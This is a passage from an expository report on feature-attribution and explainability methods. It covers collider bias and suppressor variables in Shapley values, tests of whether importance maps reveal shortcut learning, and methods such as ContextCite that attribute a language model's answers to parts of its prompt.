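For a small breakfast with C = 30, the expected reading is 97 without diabetes and 137 with it, so the probability of diabetes given a reading of 135 is 0.996. For a large breakfast with C = 90, the expected readings are 121 and 161, and the probability of diabetes given the same reading is only 0.016.

A doctor who knows only about a patient's breakfast can do no better than tell everyone they are healthy, which is wrong for 15% of patients. The best rule that uses only glucose is wrong for 5.0%, and the best rule that uses both is wrong for 1.5%. A good model therefore has to use breakfast, even though breakfast alone is useless for diagnosis.

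The Shapley values of such a model make a large breakfast look protective. Take the patient with G = 135 and C = 90, and use conditional replacement. If breakfast comes first, the probability stays at 0.15, so breakfast gets no credit. If it comes after glucose, the probability falls from 0.37 to 0.016. The average change is −0.18. (Marginal replacement also gives a negative value, because the output falls as C rises.)

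The diagram shows where the negative value comes from:

breakfast → glucose ← diabetes.

Glucose is a collider, like the audit that made a building's age and energy use seem related. Breakfast and diabetes both affect it. They are independent among all patients, but not among patients with a glucose reading of 135. A large breakfast could explain that reading, so the patients who ate one are less likely to have diabetes. This association is called collider bias. It is real and useful for diagnosis, but eating more before a blood test does not lower anyone's risk of diabetes.

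### Large weights on channels without a signal

Paul Horst wrote about features of this kind in 1941. They became a concern in brain imaging when researchers began training linear classifiers on many measurement channels at once and treating a large weight as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that this inference can be wrong even when the classifier is perfect.

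In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

If channel x₁ records a brain signal plus noise, and channel x₂ records only the same noise, then x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. The best weights are therefore 1 and −1, which are equally large even though x₂ contains no brain signal. In another example, the channel without the signal gets twice the weight of the channel with it. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

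To fix this in linear models, they propose replacing each weight with the covariance between that channel and the model's output. They call the result an activation pattern. In the heartbeat example, the output is s, which has a covariance of Var(s) with the first channel and zero with the second.

In a test on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, a disturbance made up 60% of the data and the signal 10%. The weights from an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. Penalizing large weights raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.76, and converting the weights to activation patterns raised it to at least 0.96. Every type of classifier consistently put large weights on one corner of the grid that contained no signal, so repeating the analysis on new datasets would not have exposed the mistake.

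Suppressors may be less of a problem when the signal is stronger. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) added artificial signals of varying strength to some of the recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain. Electrodes without an added signal rarely ranked among the ten with the largest weights, especially when the signal was strong and present at many electrodes. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives. The background noise came from a real brain, so the test was more realistic than one with a dominant artificial disturbance. But a researcher with real data doesn't know how strong the signal is or how many electrodes record it, so they can't easily tell whether the weights are safe to interpret.

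### Must an important feature be associated with the outcome?

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed a minimum requirement for explanations: a method should call a feature important only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. In symbols,

X_j is important ⇒ P(X_j, Y) ≠ P(X_j) P(Y).

A blood marker may indicate a disease that is equally common in men and women, while the marker's normal level differs between them. A good model uses sex to adjust for that difference. A clinician who sees sex on the list of important features may wrongly conclude that one sex is at greater risk.

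Most common methods fail the requirement. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for the scores in a two-feature problem and found that permutation importance, among others, gives a suppressor a positive score. In the heartbeat example, the channel without any signal can look almost as important as the other. If s has a variance of 1 and d has a variance of 4, shuffling x₁ raises the squared error by 10, and shuffling x₂, the channel without signal, raises it by 8. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, also list LIME, integrated gradients, partial dependence plots and both versions of SHAP among the methods that can assign importance to suppressors. In photographs, lighting or a watermark could be a suppressor. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and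 colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may need to subtract a watermark from the object underneath.

The model does use the suppressor. If a nurse enters C = 90 for a patient who ate 30, the output falls from 0.996 to 0.016 and the doctor misses a case of diabetes. A feature list that omitted breakfast would hide this risk. It would also mislead a hospital that wanted to stop recording breakfast, since the model's error rate would rise from 1.5% to 5.0%. Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation of a particular model should credit the features that this model uses, and Haufe and colleagues agree that most existing methods are designed to find these features. The negative Shapley value correctly describes the model's output, but it would be a mistake to interpret it as a fact about diabetes.

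Haufe and colleagues' stronger argument is that people want explanations to help them judge whether a model is fair or sensible, and knowing that the model uses a feature isn't enough for that. Suppose an employer uses a test on which men score five points higher than equally able women, and ability does not differ between the sexes on average. A model that predicts job performance could subtract five points from every man's score. Sex would then get a substantial importance score, although the model uses it to give equally able men and women the same prediction. If an auditor made the employer remove sex from the model, the predictions would again favor men over equally able women.

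This is a good reason to ask how a model uses each feature, but it does not justify leaving suppressors off the list. The requirement suits claims about the outcome, but even there it is only a minimum. A patient's temperature would meet it, for example, although it is an effect of the infection and not a cause.

### Why scoring each feature alone is not enough

One way to meet the requirement is to score each feature by its own relationship with the outcome. Breakfast then gets zero because on its own it has no relationship with diabetes. Activation patterns work in much the same way. Martin and Haufe describe the methods in several later papers, including *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), as refitting one feature at a time.

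This approach also gives a score of zero to features that matter only together. For example, when two switches control a light under the XOR rule, flipping either one always changes the light, but both score zero because neither is informative alone. The switches also fail the association requirement, so it is too strict even for claims about the outcome.

Martin and Haufe make the same point with the product Y = X₁X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their example fails because X₁ is informative by itself. Y is 1 a quarter of the time overall, but half the time when X₁ is 1. The example works if the values are −1 and 1 instead. Y is then 1 when the two variables match and −1 when they differ, which is the XOR rule with the labels reversed.

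A switch and a suppressor therefore look the same in several tests. Each is unrelated to the outcome on its own, but adds information once the other feature is known and is necessary for the best prediction. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) offers a way to tell them apart, which is to fit the best model that only adds up a separate curve for each feature. Any predictive power this model misses comes from an interaction between the features. The rest of the difference between the features' joint power and the sum of their separate powers comes from their dependence on each other.

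An additive model of the switches predicts nothing, so all their predictive power comes from interaction. In the heartbeat example, x₁ alone accounts for a fifth of the variance of s, x₂ alone accounts for none, and the two together account for all of it. The additive model x₁ − x₂ predicts s perfectly, so interaction contributes nothing and the extra four fifths come from the dependence between x₁ and x₂.

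This is more informative than a single score, and it needs no causal diagram. But it still describes how features help to predict, and the same dependence could have a different cause. If x₂ affected the outcome both directly and through x₁, and the two effects cancelled exactly, the numbers would be the same. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but predictive power alone cannot rule it out.

### Setting the other features instead of observing them

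Martin and Haufe propose to remove collider bias with a causal diagram. Their method, cc-Shapley (short for causal context Shapley), keeps the Shapley average over all sets S of other features but changes what each set contributes. Instead of observing the features in S, it sets them by intervention:

contribution of X_j = E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

If a doctor used an infusion to set every patient's glucose to 135, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes. Learning what a patient ate would then leave the probability of diabetes at 0.15, so breakfast contributes 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. To score glucose, the doctor would instead give every patient the same breakfast and then measure their glucose. The reading would still be informative about diabetes, and knowing the breakfast would make it more informative.

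For two patients with a reading of 135, the scores are:

| | C = 30 | C = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of diabetes | 0.996 | 0.016 |
| Shapley value of breakfast | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Shapley value of glucose | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| cc-Shapley value of breakfast | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley value of glucose | 0.53 | 0.04 |

The cc-Shapley method does not intervene on the feature it scores. This matters because diabetes raises glucose, not the other way round. If the doctor also set the glucose to score it, the reading would carry no information about diabetes and both features would get zero, as they do with the earlier do-Shapley method. A high cc-Shapley value for glucose therefore means that glucose is informative about diabetes, not that lowering it would cure the disease.

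cc-Shapley gives credit to the two switches, which scoring each feature alone does not. Neither switch has a cause in the diagram, so the probability that the light is on is the same whether we set a switch to a position or observe it there. When the light is on, each switch gets 1/4, the same as its ordinary Shapley value. Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley meets the association requirement if the diagram is faithful. The diagram of the switches is not faithful, because each switch affects the light but is statistically independent of it.

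Unlike ordinary Shapley values, cc-Shapley values do not generally add up to the difference between a prediction and the average, as Martin and Haufe acknowledge. For the patient with C = 90, the probability of diabetes is 0.13 below the average of 0.15. The ordinary Shapley values add up to −0.13, but the cc-Shapley values add up to 0.04. A doctor who wants to know why the model gave this patient a low risk needs the negative score for breakfast, which cc-Shapley removes.

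### Tests of cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe first simulated 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and an outcome. They measured how the slope of the outcome on one feature changed when they added a second feature to the analysis. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the slope considerably, while setting it by intervention left the slope almost unchanged. An algorithm inferred the causal diagrams from the data, which is possible for linear systems whose noise isn't normally distributed.

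The next simulation shows that collider bias can also reverse the score of a feature that is associated with the outcome. Diabetes becomes more likely as body mass index rises, from 12% at an index of 25 to 27% at 35. Both body mass index and diabetes raise two measures of blood sugar, one current and one long-term. Among people with the same blood sugar, those with a higher index are less likely to have diabetes, because their weight already explains part of the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore made a high index look protective, while cc-Shapley counted it as a sign of diabetes.

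For a test on real data, Martin and Haufe used measurements of eight proteins in cells, with a published causal diagram, and predicted the level of the protein PKA. Considered alone, higher levels of another protein, PKC, went with slightly higher levels of PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values remained slightly positive. This is expected if the method removes collider bias, since PKC is connected to PKA through several colliders. But nobody knows the correct importance scores for these proteins. Martin and Haufe also calculated both kinds of score on data simulated from a model they had fitted using the published diagram, so the test could not show whether the diagram was right.

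The main obstacle to using cc-Shapley is that it requires a known causal diagram. In the body mass index example, every pair of variables has an arrow between them, so a diagram in which blood sugar causes diabetes, rather than the reverse, could fit the data equally well. An analyst who chose that diagram would treat the negative association at a given blood sugar as an effect of body mass index, and the method would no longer correct it. Medical knowledge settles the direction in this case, but for most tables with dozens of columns, nobody has a complete diagram. The method also assumes that the diagram omits no common causes.

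Even with a correct diagram, the calculation is feasible only for tables with few features. Each feature needs a separate prediction model for every set of other features, so 20 features require more than ten million models. Martin and Haufe did not test faster approximations. Images are also difficult because a pixel may show a wing in one photograph and the sky in the next, so it has no fixed place in a causal diagram.

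## Can importance scores reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature?

A spurious feature predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that may not hold where people use the model. For example, a hospital's name printed on an X-ray can predict disease if that hospital treats the sickest patients, but it is useless elsewhere. Researchers call reliance on such a feature shortcut learning. Ordinary accuracy tests often miss shortcut learning because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. Many people therefore hope importance scores will reveal it.

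### A watermark on horse pictures

The best-known success is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older type of model that uses Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of an image. Both recognised horses accurately.

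To explain the outputs, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the model, dividing the output among the inputs until every pixel has a score. For the neural network, the high scores were on the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector model, they were in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a previously unreported tag naming their source.

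Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the Fisher vector model's confidence in the label "horse" but hardly affected the neural network. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

The edits are stronger evidence than the map because they show directly that the tag changes the output, but the map was still useful for choosing which edit to try. The researchers also wrote a program, SpRAy, that groups similar maps, and it led them to a shortcut in the neural network. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they checked the maps for all 20 classes by eye.

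### Side markers on chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected a problem with the data that several groups had used to train networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, because the positive and negative images came from different collections. They built a similar dataset from 408 positive images, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. In such a dataset, any consistent difference between the two collections predicts the disease perfectly. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that a system can therefore learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

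DeGrave and colleagues' network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Importance maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image edges, arrows and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The team trained another network to make negative images look positive and vice versa, and it often changed these letters too.

Finally, they swapped side markers between positive and negative images. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative images lowered them. Almost any edit might change the output a little, so they also swapped random patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect.

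This example supports using maps alongside other tests. The X-rays from Spain showed that something was wrong, the maps suggested a possible cause, and the swaps confirmed it. Testing on another hospital's data alone would not have been enough, because some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, worked in both datasets.

### One watermark, three training sets

A highlighted watermark is evidence of a shortcut only if the map would look different for a model that does not rely on the watermark. Clark and colleagues tested this with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset:

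- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- In the version without watermarks, no picture had it.

They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

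| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Without watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated a dog. The balanced networks did equally well on all three test sets. A useful map should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones.

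Clark and colleagues applied five methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and two variants of LRP. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was usually about 2 when the watermark was visible and about 1 when it was not, whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data. The watermark's visibility explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the type of training data explained only 2% to 3%.

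The 2% to 3% figure probably understates what the maps can reveal, because it comes from pictures with and without the watermark taken together, and the visibility of the watermark accounts for most of the variation among them. The share would probably be higher among watermarked pictures alone. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance in the confounded networks, and the difference was statistically significant. But even for watermarked pictures, the two distributions of importance were hard to tell apart by eye, except with one variant of LRP. An auditor with one network and a few maps would have little chance of noticing the difference.

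The highest scores came from networks trained on data without watermarks. Those scores may partly reflect a real effect of watermarks on the output, because these networks became less accurate when watermarks appeared, but they cannot indicate a learned shortcut. The balanced networks may also have used the watermark as a suppressor.

These results cast doubt on the idea that a highlighted watermark is enough to show that a model relies on a shortcut. The finding about the horse pictures still holds, because the edits had confirmed it. The two classifiers in that study also had very different maps for the same pictures, so maps can depend on the model.

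### The same picture with its colours stored in reverse

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 meant brightest and 1 meant darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But GradientSHAP and one variant of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was visible. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the other variant of LRP still gave the area more importance.

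For example, suppose that the output rises by w for each unit of a watermark pixel's brightness, and that the pixel has a brightness of 0.9. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the pixel a score of 0.9w. On the reversed scale, the pixel has a value of 0.1 and the output changes by −w per unit, so the score is −0.1w. The output is the same, but the score is one-ninth the size because zero now stands for white and the pixel is nearly white.

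A second study made the overall lightness of animal and vehicle pictures predict their class. Every method except deconvolution gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures than in darker ones, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness as a shortcut.

The experiments were limited to one common type of network and the default settings of each method. They also ignored whether a score was positive or negative. A confounded network should treat the watermark as evidence for "dog", so signed scores might have separated the networks better. All five methods work with gradients or pass the output backwards through the network, so the results do not show how well plain removal would work. For a known watermark, plain removal would mean comparing the outputs for the same picture with and without it, which is how Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed their shortcut.

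### Planted tags, stripes and blurs

Researchers often check explanation methods by planting a feature, as Clark and colleagues did. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on a feature if adding it to a picture switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if each planted feature did so less than 10% of the time.

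They then compared the maps for tagged pictures with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match. For maps of the plain gradient, the averages were:

| Task | Model relies on the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

In the dog pictures, the map matched the tag more closely when the model did not rely on the tag than when it did. Without the column for normal models, the method would appear to detect the tag fairly well. None of the methods consistently detected reliance on the blur, which is much less noticeable than a tag.

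Adebayo and colleagues focused mainly on features that the user does not know about. An engineer who has never heard of the tag may look only at pictures without it, and the maps for those pictures did not reliably show that anything was wrong. In a user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models with a shortcut, importance maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with the maps, even when the researchers had warned participants about possible spurious features.

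Other tests have been more favourable. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes that some explanations may be effective even when the user does not know the spurious feature. This need not contradict the user study, since people can miss a measurable difference between maps. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a patch to a growing share of the training pictures so that networks learned to associate it with dogs. They then added the patch to pictures of ships. The more common the patch had been in training, the larger the share of the top-scoring tenth of pixels that fell inside it. The patch in the test pictures stayed the same, so its appearance alone cannot explain the increase.

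One weakness of testing with planted features is that they tend to be conspicuous, so a method that merely highlights bright areas or sharp edges will find most of them. Another is that the ideal map marks only the planted feature, although a model that relies on a tag may also use the bones. Comparing maps from models that do and do not rely on the feature helps with both problems. But a method that finds a bright tag may still miss a subtle shortcut in real data.

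### Deleting the highest-scoring pixels

Unlike planting a feature, which requires training a special model, a deletion test works on an existing one. The analyst deletes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far accuracy falls, assuming that deleting important pixels will reduce it the most. But the model then has to extrapolate to pictures with missing pixels.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their network's accuracy fell from 76.7% on complete pictures to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. But networks trained on pictures altered in this way reached 63.5%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the altered pictures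 were unlike those it was trained on.

Their solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Score every pixel in every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures.
5. Repeat this for other percentages and compare the results with those for random scores.

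Three gradient methods, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did worse than random scores. Networks could learn more from pictures that had lost the pixels these methods ranked as important than from pictures that had lost random pixels. Two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of a picture did much better than random scores.

Like leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), ROAR tests retrained models, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that these can still use redundant copies of the deleted information. ROAR is therefore a poor way to check whether a map reveals a shortcut. If a map correctly shows that a horse classifier relies on a tag, a network retrained without the tags can learn to recognise the horses themselves, and ROAR will then give the correct map a bad score.

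A map can also get a good score without reflecting the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with two coin tosses, x₁ and x₂, and an outcome equal to x₁. Suppose one method names whichever toss the model uses, while another always names x₁. Deleting x₁ removes all information about the outcome, so the second method gets the best possible score even though its answer is the same for every model.

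The shape of the deleted area also matters. On a set of bird photographs, networks retrained with a random half of the pixels deleted were 71% accurate, but only 28% accurate when the deleted half was a single random rectangle. Scattered gaps are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels. Blurring a map makes the deleted pixels clump together, and it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses only the map and so cannot add information about the model. Song and colleagues found the same problem in ROAD, a later variant of ROAR. The pattern of deleted pixels can also give away the answer, which is the leakage that EVAL-X was designed to detect.

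### An impossibility theorem

It might seem that a better method could avoid these failures. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that methods with two common properties cannot reliably answer some of the questions that auditors ask. The properties are:

- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over a set of baseline cases.
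- The method is linear, meaning that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The question is whether a small change in a feature, such as a slightly brighter watermark, would change the output for this case.

An example with one feature shows the difficulty. Suppose that the watermark's brightness can range from 0 to 100, that it is 50 in the picture, and that half of the baseline cases have a brightness of 0 and half have 100. Completeness then fixes the score as the output at 50 minus the average of the outputs at 0 and 100. Consider three models:

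| Model | Output at 0 and at 100 | Output between 40 and 60 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | always 5 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 5 at 50, rising by 1 per unit | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 at 50, rising by 1 per unit | 0 |

Models A and B have the same score, but only B is sensitive to small changes in brightness. Models B and C behave identically near 50 but have different scores. A model with a score of zero may therefore still use the watermark, and a model with a high score may be unaffected by a small change.

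The theorem applies to any rule that uses only such a score to decide which of two ways a model behaves near the case. If the rule is guaranteed to detect sensitivity at least 90% of the time, it will also wrongly flag some insensitive models at least 90% of the time. Flagging 90% of models at random would give the same guarantee.

There are two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and that some baseline cases lie outside the range of changes in question. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any way near the case and differently farther away, as in the table. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and SHAP gives the right answer for them.

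The theorem is about the worst case, and importance scores may be more reliable on trained networks than on the three models above, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the scores could predict if changing a feature by up to a tenth of its range would noticeably change the output, and whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they are weaker evidence about watermarks, which cover many pixels.

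The theorem doesn't cover leave-one-out scores, because they need not add up to any particular total. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also drops completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity. Leave-one-out scores can still be unreliable, because they also compare the case with a stand-in value that may be far from it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit that applies to correlated features. If one model relies more on the first of two correlated features, and an equally good model relies more on the second, no single ranking of the features can be right for both models. A watermark that nearly always appears with a horse could cause this problem.

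### Testing the suspected feature directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model enough times to answer it. To find out whether small changes to a feature matter, an analyst can try n random values near the current one and report sensitivity if the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount ε. A model that ignores the feature never triggers this test. If the output changes by at most L per unit and the values lie within a distance δ, the test detects a sensitive model with a probability of at least

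1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels, the test needs about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%.

An auditor who suspects a particular watermark doesn't have to search for every change that might matter. Testing the watermark takes only two runs per picture, one before pasting it in and one after. The same approach works for text. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to check text classifiers for suspicious cues, such as a word that often appears in positive reviews. The first stage uses texts that contain the cue but do not have the label associated with it. If the classifier gives these texts that label significantly more often than it does texts without the cue, a second stage tests the classifier on altered versions of texts. The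 second stage is necessary because the cue may occur alongside other words that cause the error.

Testing directly for a shortcut requires suspecting a particular feature, so the hardest shortcuts to find are those that nobody has thought of. Importance maps can still suggest candidates, especially if an analyst compares many of them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes dividing pictures into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance, and using statistical tests to compare different models' rankings across a dataset. However, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that combining maps across a dataset can hide a shortcut that appears in different places or in only some of the pictures. For instance, a tag that is sometimes in the left corner and sometimes in the right might not stand out in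 the average map.

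## What does removing parts of a prompt show about a language model?

It is especially easy to test a suspected feature directly in a language model, because anyone can delete a sentence from the prompt and run the model again. Suppose a company gives a model a folder of documents and asks how many people work at its branch office, and the model answers "10". A feature here can be a token (a word or part of a word, the unit the model reads and writes), a sentence, a whole document, or a hint such as "I think it's 10". As with patches of a picture, the size of the feature affects the explanation. The fact may still be readable after one token is deleted, and deleting a whole document removes many other facts too.

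There are two common ways to measure the effect. The first keeps the original answer fixed and measures how probable it is after the deletion. A model writes one token at a time, so this probability is a product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The second measure has the model answer again and checks whether the answer has changed or is still correct. If a deletion lowers the probability of "10" from 0.99 to 0.60, the first measure shows a large effect, but the second may show none because "10" is still the most likely answer.

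### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that ranks the parts of a prompt in five steps:

1. Split the documents into sources, usually sentences.
2. Toss a coin for each source to decide whether to delete it.
3. Run the model on what is left, together with the question, and record the probability p of the original answer.
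4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 32 times, and convert each p to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Fit a lasso that predicts the log odds from which sources were present.

With v_i = 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is not, the fitted model is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b₀ + Σ b_i v_i,

and b_i is the importance score of source i. Log odds suit a linear model better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit. For a long answer, p is tiny and the log odds are almost the same as log p. The method is close to LIME with equal weights for all the altered copies.

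In one example, the model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. ContextCite found them with 32 runs, whereas deleting each sentence in turn would have taken 98. The lasso can fit 98 weights to 32 runs because it sets most of the weights to zero. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

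Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require combining several documents (HotpotQA), and summaries of news stories. They measured how far the answer's log probability fell when they deleted the top-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out scores, gradients, similarity of meaning and attention weights. Attention weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how much each token draws on the others, did nearly as well as ContextCite on one model but poorly on the other.

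ContextCite also predicts the effects of deletions well on newer models. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.90 for Qwen3-32B on the same three datasets. They also point out that such tests favour methods like ContextCite, which fits its weights to the effects of random deletions, because the tests measure those same effects. The results are good evidence that the scores predict what deletion does, but that may not be what a reader wants to know.

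### Repeated facts, broken sentences and long answers

If two documents both say that the branch office has 10 staff, deleting either one changes nothing, as with the smoke and heat sensors. ContextCite does better than leave-one-out here because some of its random deletions remove both. But the credit shrinks quickly as a fact is repeated. Suppose m sentences state the fact, and the log odds fall by D only when all of them are gone. Any one sentence then matters only in runs that have lost the other m − 1, so before the lasso's penalty its weight is

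b = D / 2^(m − 1).

Each copy gets half of D if there are two copies, but only a sixteenth if there are five, and the penalty may then reduce all five shares to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the linear model to fail in such cases, and suggest checking its predictions on a few deletions that were not used to fit it.

Repetition is common because a search for one question tends to return documents with overlapping content, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B cybersecurity questions with six relevant passages each. Giving the model only the passage that ContextCite ranked first recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from all six, but deleting that passage from the six lost only 7% of the gain.

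In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) used 200 HotpotQA questions to measure the effect of single passages. They gave Qwen-3 8B five retrieved passages per question and chose one to change, preferably one that the model had cited and that contained a fact needed for the answer. The table also shows a test of GPT-5.2 on 100 questions.

| Change to the chosen passage | Qwen-3 8B correct | GPT-5.2 correct |
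|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 69% |
| Remove it | 28.5% | 48% |
| Replace it with an unhelpful passage | 27.0% | 49% |
| Add a second copy | 58.5% | 67% |

One experiment removed two supporting passages from Qwen-3 8B's prompt for each of 51 questions, first separately and then together. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct words. Removing the first passage lowered the score by 0.205 on average, removing the second lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. Much of the gap between single and joint removal arises because some questions depended on the first passage and others on the second, so the averages overstate how redundant the passages were. Removing both lowered the score by only 0.046 more, on average, than removing whichever passage mattered more for each question. The passages were clearly redundant for 13.7% of the questions, where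 the model could do without either one but not both.

Deletion can also change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Replacing the deleted words with blank markers avoids joining unrelated sentences, but a prompt full of markers is unlike ordinary text, so the model may have to extrapolate, as with questions shortened to the word "did". ContextCite's scores describe prompts missing about half their sentences, so they may not be a good guide to the complete prompt. Removing whole passages is safer because the remaining text stays grammatical. In Jain and Vedam's test, replacing a passage did about as much harm as removing it, so the harm was probably not caused by the prompt being shorter.

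Long answers are also harder to score because the model can word them in many ways. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, which makes the whole answer 12% likely. If a deletion lowers each probability to 0.8, the answer becomes 1.2% likely, although the model might still generate the same facts in other words. An analyst can instead compare the meanings of the old and new answers, but the scores then depend on how the analyst measures similarity.

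ContextCite can score one sentence of an answer at a time, given the sentences before it. But if the answer is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", deleting the birth year from the documents may hardly affect the second sentence, because the first still gives the year.

### Words that matter only together

A linear model gives every feature a single score, so it describes a phrase such as "never fails" poorly. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film review "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Methods with one score per word scored both "never" and "fails" as positive, although masking "never" alone turned the predicted sentiment negative.

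SPEX describes the output as a sum over sets of features,

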